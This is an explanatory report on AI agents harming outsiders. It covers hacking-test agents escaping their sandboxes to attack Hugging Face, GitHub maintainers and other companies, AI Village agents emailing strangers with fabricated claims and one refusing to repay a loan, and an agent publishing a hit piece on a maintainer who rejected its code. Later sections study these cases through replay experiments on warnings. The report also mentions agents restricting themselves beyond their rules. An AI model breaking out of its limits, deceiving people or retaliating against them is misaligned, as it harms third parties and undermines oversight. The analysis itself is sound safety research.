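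The next, more direct warning came after agents in an ExploitGym run took control of the package service as administrators on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the following day. The people who responded traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

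The agents' activity continued for another week, until it made the service unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weakness the agents had used, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July the agents began getting out again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

Once online, the agents reasoned that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their exercises, including solutions. Between 10 and 13 July they got into its systems by combining exposed user credentials with flaws in the company's own software. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems. Less than 13 hours after reaching the first worker, they had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's internal services. One agent copied rows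 from a private dataset into a public one. Another altered a private code repository and opened a draft pull request, but none of this reached Hugging Face's released software.

The agents also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. They used somebody's account at a service that OpenAI does not name to store files and credentials for their attacks. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing provider, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal has confirmed that its platform was not compromised. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI reported in an update that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services.

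This is the only one of the three organisations' cases on which outside investigators have published findings. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the investigation's scope as 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as only the week from 7 July.

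On either version, the dates exclude the episodes in May and OpenAI's response after the attack. The investigators studied how the agents behaved, so OpenAI's own report remains the main source on how the company handled the warnings. That report is fairly frank in saying that some early signals could, with hindsight, have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the message board was when they repaired the service in early July.

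### Disclosures by other companies

Järviniemi and colleagues cite an August post by Meta about a misconfigured outside test of the hacking skills of its model Muse Spark 1.1. They also cite a September NBC News report in which Google said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. That same month, OpenAI published notices about two further incidents, which it labels DSEwiki and RubyGems.

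The number of disclosures is not a reliable count of separate failures, because one faulty scenario can produce an announcement from every company that used it, and Irregular does not name the customers whose models attacked the real domain. The number of companies involved does show that the behaviour is not limited to one developer's models. Irregular makes a similar point about its own case. The domain lacked several common protections, and the firm thinks most of the leading models would have found it easy to exploit.

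### Who noticed, and when outsiders heard

| Test and model | Internet access | Runs with attacks on outsiders | Effect on outsiders | Who noticed | When outsiders were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Deliberately open | 10 of 122 | Maintainers deceived and pressured; brief control of one user's container | A GitHub user and a maintainer; AISI's security monitoring | GitHub before the report of 4 August; users with GitHub's help |
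| Anthropic and Irregular: Opus 4.7 | Meant to be closed, open by mistake | 4 | Credentials and user data taken from one company; records deleted | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | 27 July |
| Anthropic and Irregular: Mythos 5 | Same | 1 | Malicious package ran on 15 systems; one company's database entered | PyPI's security systems removed the package; Anthropic found the cause later | 27 July |
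| Anthropic and Irregular: internal research model | Same | 1 | One company's application broken into | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | 27 July |
| Anthropic and Irregular, January: early Opus 4.6 | Same | 1 | Outside systems broken into | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September |
| OpenAI, July: research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | Meant to be closed, agents broke out | Several, with agents cooperating | Hugging Face's live systems, code and credentials; accounts at other services | Hugging Face | 20 July |

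Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. It did not yet know who was responsible and, as Willison notes, described the attacker as an agent running on an unknown language model. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, and only because its agents had by then attacked OpenAI as well. An alert about activity inside its research systems led its security team to files that the agents had stored elsewhere, which contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

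AISI acted more quickly once it knew of the problem, ending all the runs within an hour of its monitoring flagging unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and a member of the public had challenged the malicious code while the agent was still running and able to argue back.

In the Anthropic cases, hardly anyone noticed at the time. PyPI's automatic systems removed the malicious package without identifying its source. Anthropic tried to contact three organisations on 27 July and had reached two by the time it published. Neither had detected the intrusion. The earliest of these incidents was in April, so at least one victim went at least about three months without knowing. Those affected by the January incident waited at least six months to find out.

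Anthropic found all three incidents one day after starting its review. That speed is to its credit, but it also suggests that the evidence had been fairly easy to find. OpenAI's disclosure, which followed Hugging Face's, prompted the review. If Hugging Face had kept quiet or had not noticed, the companies in the Irregular tests might have waited much longer to learn of the incidents.

Irregular says such cases are hard to spot because the agent is supposed to be hacking, so the log of a test is full of suspicious activity, and ordinary security tools flag much of the permitted activity too. The incidents usually began late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. Before a model is deployed, Irregular usually has about 48 to 72 hours to run its simulations. It typically runs at least thousands of them across several models, including the one due for release and a baseline.

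OpenAI's June alert shows the same difficulty. The staff on call correctly traced the strange activity to a hacking test, which may have made it seem less alarming. But if a test is supposed to have no internet access, there is a simpler signal, because any traffic to the outside world means something has gone wrong, whatever the agent is doing.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

AISI and Anthropic have published enough figures to work out how often agents attacked outsiders.

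| Test | What counts as a case | Cases and runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | Out-of-scope action, successful or not | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | Same | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Anthropic, all models in the July review | Unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004%, or 1 in 23,500 |

Counting Anthropic's three incidents instead of its six runs gives 3 in 141,006, or about 1 in 47,000. The six runs compare better with AISI's figures, which also count runs. Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

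The measured rate of attacks on outsiders was nearly 5,000 times as high for Mythos 5 in AISI's test as for Claude models in Anthropic's tests, but hardly any of that difference can be attributed to the models themselves.

AISI counted failed attempts, such as a pull request that the maintainer refused, while Anthropic counted only cases in which the agent got in. Almost none of AISI's cases would meet Anthropic's standard, and the most likely exception is the suspicious user's container. Anthropic's total might rise if it included failed attempts, since a search for break-ins can miss an agent that tried to get into a real website and failed.

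The agents also had different opportunities. Every agent in AISI's test had open internet access and hard tasks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's 141,006 runs include every run in which a model could have obtained access, and in many of them the agent may never have looked beyond its exercise or had a reason to. At least two of Anthropic's first three incidents began when an agent could not reach its intended target. A fairer rate would count only runs in which the agent was both connected and stuck, but Anthropic's July report does not give that number. If it were 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, six cases would be 0.6%, about 140 times the published rate.

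The 122 runs are also a selected sample. They come from one evaluation, which AISI reported because something went wrong in it. Anthropic's total covers a large body of past testing, nearly all of which went as planned. AISI has said it is auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour. Adding those evaluations would lower the rate if they were uneventful, but might not if the audit finds more cases.

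AISI and Anthropic also detected incidents differently. AISI had only 122 transcripts, so its staff could combine automated scanning with close reading by experts. Anthropic had 141,006, each covering up to a day or more of activity, which was too many to read. It first relied on an automated search, which missed the transcripts of the January incident, so its rate is best treated as a minimum. Adding that incident brings the cases to seven, but it is then unclear how many runs to divide by, because the 481 million transcripts in the wider search include too much unrelated material to give a meaningful rate.

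A rate per run would hardly make sense for the attack on Hugging Face, because it treats each run as a separate trial of what an agent would do by itself. The agents shared credentials and working techniques on their message board, so one agent could start from what another had already achieved. AISI's figures have a milder form of this problem, because some of its agents reused what an earlier one had left on GitHub.

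Comparing models within a single test avoids most of these difficulties. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If both models were equally prone to this and the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The runs were not fully independent, so the evidence is weaker than the 2% figure suggests. But Järviniemi and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in their 100 simulated scenarios, where Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Mythos 5 was therefore probably the more dangerous of the two to test in this way.

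The harm to outsiders depends less on the rate of attacks than on how many there are and how far each one gets. Anthropic's test had a rate that looks negligible, far below AISI's, but its agents took data from real companies and deleted some of it, whereas AISI's agents mostly failed. At a rate of 1 in 23,500, an evaluator who runs a few dozen tests can expect no incidents, but one who runs 141,000 can expect six.

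## What happened when agents were put among the public on purpose?

In the hacking tests, agents involved outsiders by straying from their exercises. Other experimenters have deliberately put agents among the public to see how they cope with ordinary websites and people. The AI Village is the main example. Its agents have raised some money for charity and hosted an event in a park, but they have also sent strangers a lot of unsolicited and often untrue email.

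### The AI Village's goals and results

Sage, an American nonprofit with loose ties to the effective altruism movement, runs the Village. In *Season 1 Recap*, one of the project's own reports, Tekofsky credits the idea to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo announced a $100,000 donation to the project and guessed that AI safety funders should be giving it about $4 million a year.

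Sage started the AI Village in April 2025 with four agents, which ran for two hours every weekday in a chat that any viewer could join. Viewers got the agents unstuck, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. Sage closed the chat to the public that summer, when newer models needed less help. By the end of the year, 19 models had worked on 16 goals, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* By August 2026, the main Village had 27 agents, and another 11 ran in a side Village open to the public.

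The goals that depended on outsiders had modest results.

| Goal | Result | What outsiders supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity, spring 2025 | $1,984 | Donations, and help in the chat |
| Celebrate a story with 100 people in person, May to June 2025 | 23 guests | Their attendance |
| Run competing merchandise stores, summer 2025 | About $200 | Purchases |
| Run an experiment on human subjects, September 2025 | 39 of the 126 responses needed | Time spent answering questions |
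| Build an audience on Substack, late 2025 | 98 subscribers for the most popular blog | Attention |
| Raise money for charity, April 2026 | $510 | Donations from 17 people |

The first fundraiser raised $8.27 per agent per hour, according to the sceptical post *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*. The post guesses that the agents used resources worth more than the charities received.

The second fundraiser raised about a quarter as much, although the newer agents were far more capable and produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, mainly blames a smaller human audience. The public could no longer join the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI had lost some of its novelty. The agents also promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AI agents. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460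 comments. The totals therefore reflect the size of the human audience more than the agents' skill at raising money, and comparing the two years does not measure progress. Tekofsky accepts this and calls the Village a "field experiment", closer to anthropology than to laboratory work.

### What would benchmarks have missed?

Tekofsky describes the Village's results as "existence proofs", meaning that they show what agents can do but not how often they do it. In one case, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 mistakenly told the other agents that it had a contact list of 93 people. They believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept missing the buttons it was trying to click, concluded that it was trapped and published a plea for help.

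Sage also searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. It found 64 cases, or roughly one in 1,700, in which an agent said it would make something up and then did so. Agents often made false claims without saying they intended to, so a monitor that looks only for stated intent would miss many false claims.

Some problems appeared only because the agents ran for so long. An agent regularly condenses its experience into notes. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, found in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that these notes tend to keep conclusions and lose the doubts attached to them. The agents once spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it did not exist, they took this for gaslighting, because they had records of looking for it. An hour-long benchmark task would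 be unlikely to reveal this problem.

Such episodes are hard to generalise from. Each model has only one copy in the Village, with one memory, so a strange habit may come from the model or only from that copy's history. Strong agents also do worse when weak ones mislead them. Some commenters on Kokotajlo's pitch worried that AI companies could use a repeatable version of the Village as a target for improving their models.

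The project has also claimed some predictive success. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026) argues that much of what OpenAI's agents did in July, such as choosing leaders, dividing up work and leaving notes for one another, had already occurred in the Village. It acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. But the Village's agents had not turned to desperate measures when their goals were impossible, so anyone who relied on the Village's record would have been less worried about impossible tasks, which OpenAI's report associates with the attack.

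### About 300 emails

In October 2025 Sage asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits a person qualifies for, and the Village's four Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. In November the goal was to create a popular puzzle game, and the same agents wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the agents tried to send about 300 emails over two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications.

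The agents' fabrications grew over time. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered, and it turned the tool down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and the agents began to cite this as an endorsement. Opus 4.1 had correctly noted the rejection in its memory but later told other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. An agent claimed in another email that Heifer's teams had cut their screening time by 90%.

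The emails about the game included made-up testimonials from teachers. Most of the agents in that campaign were fairly accurate at first but drifted from the facts after five to ten messages. Tekofsky found no statement in their reasoning that they meant to deceive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven emails, however, were truthful.

Heifer arguably fared worse than the email recipients, who could delete the message. Heifer had only replied politely, but the agents then used its name to recommend a product it had rejected.

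Anyone who relied on the project's public timeline would have missed all this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summary of the poverty goal, and AI Digest published it with a warning that it might be inaccurate. The summary recorded more than 50 emails, no responses and "no real-world impact achieved". Tekofsky found the Heifer replies and the false claims by reading what the agents had written.

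The agents' experiment on human subjects had already affected outsiders in September. Sage had to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and about whether an ethics board had approved the study. The agents then discovered that they had never set up the conditions they meant to compare, so the 39 participants had given their time to an experiment that could not produce the intended comparison.

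### Random acts of kindness

Tekofsky published a light-hearted account of the emails on 21 November 2025. Sage had not yet forbidden unsolicited email. On 25 December the agents' goal was to "do random acts of kindness", and Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank well-known programmers.

Within half an hour it had emailed Anders Hejlsberg at Microsoft, Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, and Rob Pike, who helped create the language Go. It got Pike's address from the public record of a code change. GPT-5.2 meanwhile sent thanks to the Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches research computing, and added that no reply was needed.

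Pike replied publicly on the social network Bluesky with a string of obscenities. He wrote that he could not remember the last time he was this angry. He objected partly to the AI industry's spending and its effect on the planet and society, and partly to a machine thanking him for his work on simpler software.

The following day, *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructed what had happened from the Village's transcripts. Willison thought Sage's November post missed the point by concentrating on the errors. He argued that agents obviously make mistakes, and that the problem was that Sage let them email strangers without a person reviewing the messages first. In his view, only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also criticised Sage for sending the messages under the name "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some people to blame Anthropic,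 although it had no part in the experiment.

Adam Binksmith of Sage answered that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the organisers had not really thought about how to handle it. Sage had now told the agents, in their standing prompt and in a message, not to send unsolicited emails. He conceded that it should probably have done so during the poverty goal. He expected the emails had wasted very little time, but said people had reacted more negatively than Sage would have predicted. He still defended the experiment as a whole. Hawking quotes him in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* as calling the observation of agents with open-ended goals "generally valuable and important".

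Binksmith is probably right about the time, since a thank-you note takes a minute to read. But Pike's complaint was not about lost time, and Sage's estimate of the harm left it out. Sage had also known for a month, from the poverty and puzzle campaigns, that its agents would email strangers on their own initiative, and it then set them a goal that practically invited them to do so. In her review of the year, Tekofsky writes that all of these events "could have been foreseen", though she adds that the severity of a given failure is hard to predict.

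### The Village in 2026

Sage later added its approval rule for contacting real people. During the April 2026 fundraiser for the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF), the agents already had an instruction not to approach people unasked. One of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), explained this in a public update, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*.

The restriction changes what the experiment measures, because an agent that cannot ask strangers for money is doing a different job from a human fundraiser. In summer 2026, agents running on GPT-5.6 limited themselves more strictly than Sage's prompts required. One filled its memory with rules about not bothering anybody, although its goal was to reach out to other AI agents.

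The approval rule covers how contact begins but has little effect on how an agent treats the people it already deals with. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's goal was to collect as much play money as possible on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. It accepted a loan of 5,000 units from a user and ended up with money tied up in bets on a tennis player, whom it had wrongly credited with two Grand Slam titles. Somebody then used a credential that the agent had left in a readable file to break into its account and take 1,765 units, which were later returned.

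When the loan came due, the agent refused to repay it. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the agent as saying that repayment would "directly contradict my goal", even if another user sent it the full amount.

*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a reconstruction by the outside observer floomf2653, reports that the agent had intended to pay until shortly before. Another agent, whose job that month was to look after the agents' wellbeing, had described the break-in and ordinary requests for repayment as a single pressure campaign. Opus 4.6 then wrote in its memory that it should ignore such pressure. The stakes were low, since the lender lost play money and had knowingly lent it to an AI agent. Still, the agent broke its word to a person outside the project some months after Sage had tightened its rules.

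As part of its response to the large volume of material, Sage has opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers and offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing them.

### An agent with an anonymous operator

In the Village, Pike's complaint led to a change within a day or so, because the email named the project and its organisers were easy to find. Scott Shambaugh had nobody to complain to. He is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and in February 2026 he rejected a small code change from an AI agent. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the project had reserved that task for human contributors. Its volunteers were already dealing with a large volume of AI-generated code.

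The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. Willison (2026) says the post accused Shambaugh of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh called the post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

The operator came forward anonymously a few days later. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator apologised to Shambaugh and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication, though outsiders cannot easily check this.

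The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, as it might in a careful test. According to Shambaugh's account of the operator's statement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the isolation was there to keep the operator's personal data from leaking, and it did nothing to keep the agent away from other people. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which made each company less likely to notice a problem.

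The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared, and the operator did not explain why. An experimenter who read the agent's output daily would have known about the attack by then and could have stopped the agent. This operator either did not read the output or did not mind the attack, and in either case the deployment hardly qualifies as an experiment.

The consequences for Shambaugh went beyond the post. Some of the press coverage attributed quotations to him that an AI model had made up, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* reports that he gave up a great deal of his privacy by telling his story.

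### A shop for people who knew

Most of the risks of Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with the AI testing firm Andon Labs, fell on people who knew about the experiment. In spring 2025 an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the office messaging system. Its email tool appeared to reach wholesalers, but the messages went only to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesalers and restocked the shelves.

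By Anthropic's account, the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800, and the steepest drop came when the agent bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Employees persuaded it to give discounts. For a while it told customers to send their payments to a nonexistent account. Around 1 April it claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie, and it contacted Anthropic's security staff when employees pointed out that it could not.

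Many of these weaknesses also appeared in the Village, whose early agents invented resources and occasionally mistook themselves for humans. In the shop, these weaknesses cost roughly $200, which the organisers paid. The drawback of this arrangement was its unusual customers. People who work at an AI company and know the shopkeeper is an AI agent may enjoy talking it into absurd purchases more than ordinary shoppers would. The losses are therefore a poor guide to how such a shop would do on the high street.

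Andon Labs also has a version with no real customers, Vending-Bench, which simulates running a vending machine business for a year. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average balance of $8,017.59, against a previous record of $5,478.16, and that the strategies it used raise questions about deception. A simulation can evidently bring out dubious business conduct as well as skill.

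### What did the outsiders add?

The recipients contributed little to the findings. Most of the 300 emails never reached anyone, and Tekofsky learned how the claims grew by reading the agents' messages, reasoning and memories, so an email to an invented address was as informative as one that arrived. Sage would have learned almost the same thing if it had held back every outgoing message without telling the agents. Heifer's replies are the main exception, because the exaggeration about the tool started with them, but a member of Sage's staff could have written a polite rejection instead.

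The imaginary contact list, the search for the missing document and Gemini's conviction that it was trapped did not depend on unwilling participants either. Agents can make things up without any contact with strangers. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company staffed by agents, and when he asked them about their weekend, several described going hiking, according to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*.

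Learning how people respond to agents required real outsiders. Simulated donors could not have shown that interest in an AI-run fundraiser would fade within a year. On Manifold, people lent the agent money, argued with it, broke into its account, and offered it profitable deals if it paid its debt. Sage's staff would have struggled to invent all of these responses. But the donors, the guests in the park and the Manifold users had all chosen to deal with an agent, so most of this knowledge came from people who were more or less willing.

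The unwilling outsiders mainly contributed their reactions. Sage learned from Pike's anger that it had misjudged how people would feel about such messages. It could have learned much of this by showing a few drafts to programmers and asking whether they would like to receive them, although people asked politely might have been less blunt.

The attack on Shambaugh showed that an operator would leave an agent like this running among volunteers and not intervene for days, which a laboratory test could not have shown. A simulated maintainer would be a better way to study how readily agents retaliate against a person who turns them down, because the real case is a single episode, and most of what is known about its set-up comes from an anonymous operator.

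## Would clearer instructions have protected outsiders?

After Rob Pike's complaint, Sage told the AI Village's agents to stop emailing strangers. A similar instruction from the organisations behind the hacking tests might not have protected outsiders.

Whether clearer instructions would have protected outsiders depends on why the agents attacked. If they attacked because the tests left them connected to outside systems, unsure of the limits and sometimes without a permitted solution, clearer instructions and better exercises should remove most of the danger. But an agent might ignore even a clear rule if the fault lies in the model, and outsiders would then need protection that does not depend on the agent's cooperation. AISI and Anthropic now accept that both the tests and the models contributed, and the experiments they published in September and October 2026 give some idea of how much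 difference an instruction can make.

### Faults in the tests

Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI as conceding that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". AISI had deliberately given agents internet access without rules for using it, but it also made mistakes. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), some of the instructions prohibited access to the network that an agent needed for the intended solution, so an agent in one of those runs had an open connection but no permitted way to finish its task.

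Willison found the attacks unsurprising under such conditions, and AISI's earlier work supports him. On 21 July, four days before the attacks began, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking capability. Cheating at an exercise is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but it was a sign that agents would not stick to the intended methods.

Anthropic's tests had other faults besides the open connection. One agent lost its target because the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident and tried to abort the task, but Anthropic had misconfigured the abort command. The agent tried to give up seven more times. In the PyPI case, a document in the exercise hinted at publishing a package. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, and publishing the package would have been harmless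 on a closed network.

Anthropic measured how much the fault mattered for one of these agents, its internal research model. It re-ran the model from the moment the target disappeared, with added instructions that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, as long as it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns every time, so a sentence or two of extra instruction would probably have prevented that break-in. When the replays started from a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet around it was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them.

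Faults in the tests don't explain everything, though. The other five models in AISI's test had the same connection and attacked nobody in 44 runs. The ten Mythos 5 runs with the faulty instructions were the closest AISI's test came to trying an explicit rule. The instructions clearly prohibited the agent from using a network, and it tried to use it anyway in seven of the runs. This did not harm outsiders, since the network was part of AISI's simulation and the ban was a mistake, which the agent may have guessed.

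XenoSpectrum also reports that in six of eight other transcripts Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. It therefore disregarded limits on that computer as well as on the open internet.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

On 30 July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures. The agents had written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. In August, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said that failures in both security controls and model behaviour had contributed to the AISI incident.

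By 9 September Anthropic was calling the behaviour in its own incidents misalignment. It described "biased reasoning", which meant interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and "recklessness", which meant continuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. But it did not withdraw the first explanation, and it still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened on an isolated network.

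Its main evidence of bias comes from the PyPI incident. Researchers showed the outputs that the agent had received, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly interpreted the evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the agent had a prompt stating that it had no internet access. An agent that trusts its prompt has good reason to think that anything it reaches is simulated. But the prompt doesn't explain why the agent's answers shifted under questioning. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched in 56% of cases to saying it was certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or cut back in only 7%.

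Anthropic found no single root cause, but it thinks training played a part. It left out of the final Mythos 5's training a set of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, an experimental version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged about 2.8, and the final Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. An outside evaluator who receives a finished model cannot change its training, only the prompt and the environment.

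### Replaying the GitHub attack

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and the AISI report by Järviniemi and colleagues both appeared on 23 October. They examine the attack on the GitHub project and include experiments that resume the attack in simulation.

A replay starts from the saved record of a real run. Researchers cut the record at a chosen point, change one thing in it, such as adding a warning, and let the model continue. They repeat this many times with and without the change and count how often the attack follows. The difference between the two rates is an estimate of the change's effect at that point in that run. In Anthropic's September replays, a second Claude model made up the replies that websites and programs would have sent, so the agent could not reach anyone real.

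Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one such point, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the rate fell to 13% when Anthropic's researchers edited the model's own notes, before the attack began, to say that its actions could harm real people. With this warning, Mythos 5 was still about as likely to attack as the worst of the other three models was without one.

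Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays. Explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%.

AISI's result seems to contradict the fall from 83% to 13%. Its researchers stated clearly that the target was a real person with no part in the evaluation, yet according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, the attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, which gave it a reason to continue. Similarly, in reasoning from the original run quoted by iTnews, the agent accepted that "GitHub is genuinely real" but still treated the developers on it as part of the exercise.

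### Does it depend on when the warning comes?

Timing may explain why the two results differ. AISI placed the models partway through an attack that an agent had begun. In Anthropic's replays, information that came this late also made almost no difference. Anthropic calls the effect "momentum". Infobae explains that after several steps, the agent comes to believe the plan is sound because of its own progress notes.

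The PyPI incident was similar. Researchers paused the record at two points and asked Mythos 5 about the consequences. Shortly after it had committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, that share had fallen to about 15%.

Anthropic's September replays allow a check on this reading, because they varied both the moment and the message.

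| Agent and moment | What the researchers added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the PyPI attack | Technical signs that the internet was real | About 45% acted outside the sandbox | About 45% |
| Mythos 5, close to a harmful action | A reminder of the exercise's scope, immediately before | 0% stopped | 90% stopped |
| Mythos 5, close to a harmful action | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 0% stopped | 40% stopped |
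| Opus 4.7, having found the real company | A record showing that the business was real | 69% engaged with its site | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, having found the real company | A notice on the company's system refusing access | 69% engaged with its site | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| Opus 4.7, having found the real company | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% engaged with its site | 0% |

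Earlier warnings did not always work better than later ones. The technical signs appeared before Mythos 5 had committed to a course of action. With them, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. The scope reminder came shortly before the harmful action and usually worked.

The message's content seems to matter at least as much as its timing. When a message states a fact about the target, the agent must decide how to act on it, and Mythos 5 tended to continue. A prohibition leaves the agent less to decide. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference, but it stopped when the operator forbade access.

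Timing may still matter. In another set of September replays, Mythos 5 was told in one explicit line, before the upload, that the host was live on the public internet. This stopped it from uploading its package by the original route in every replay, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. AISI's statement about the maintainer was also plain, but it came during an attack and had no such effect. These are different incidents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

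The two October experiments also differ in where the warning appeared. Anthropic wrote it into the model's own notes, and a model may give more weight to something it seems to have concluded itself. In September, when Anthropic inserted a statement that the environment was real into the internal research model's reasoning, the model backed off in every replay, compared with 14% of replays with a neutral insertion and 5.5% with none. The fall from 83% to 13% may therefore overstate what an operator could achieve by putting the same warning in the prompt. To find out, researchers would have to give an identically worded warning at several moments, in both the prompt and the notes.

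The scope reminder also became much less effective within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 55% of replays when the reminder came one turn earlier, down from 90%, and in 45% and 40% when it came two and three turns earlier. This raises doubts about rules in an opening prompt, which the agent may have read more than a thousand actions earlier. But most of the drop came with the first added turn, and an agent may give a standing rule more weight than a remark in the middle of a run, so the figures don't show that such a rule would eventually stop working.

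### Limits of the replays

The October replays come mainly from one transcript and cover only a few models. In September, the ranking of the models changed with the transcript. Opus 5 always declined to proceed at the decisive moment of the PyPI incident, but almost never declined at the decisive moment of the research model's run. The comparison models also had to continue from another model's history, which they might never have produced themselves. This matters less for Mythos 5, because it had taken the earlier actions itself.

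The stopping rates are hard to extrapolate to a long run. The research model's 5.5% rate is for a stretch of up to ten actions. If each stretch were an independent chance to stop, the agent would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The agents also ran without the usual filters. Anthropic studied three incidents in depth and found that the cyber classifiers on its public models would have blocked each one within the first 7,000 tokens. The rates are therefore relevant to evaluators who switch the filters off, but they are weak evidence about ordinary use.

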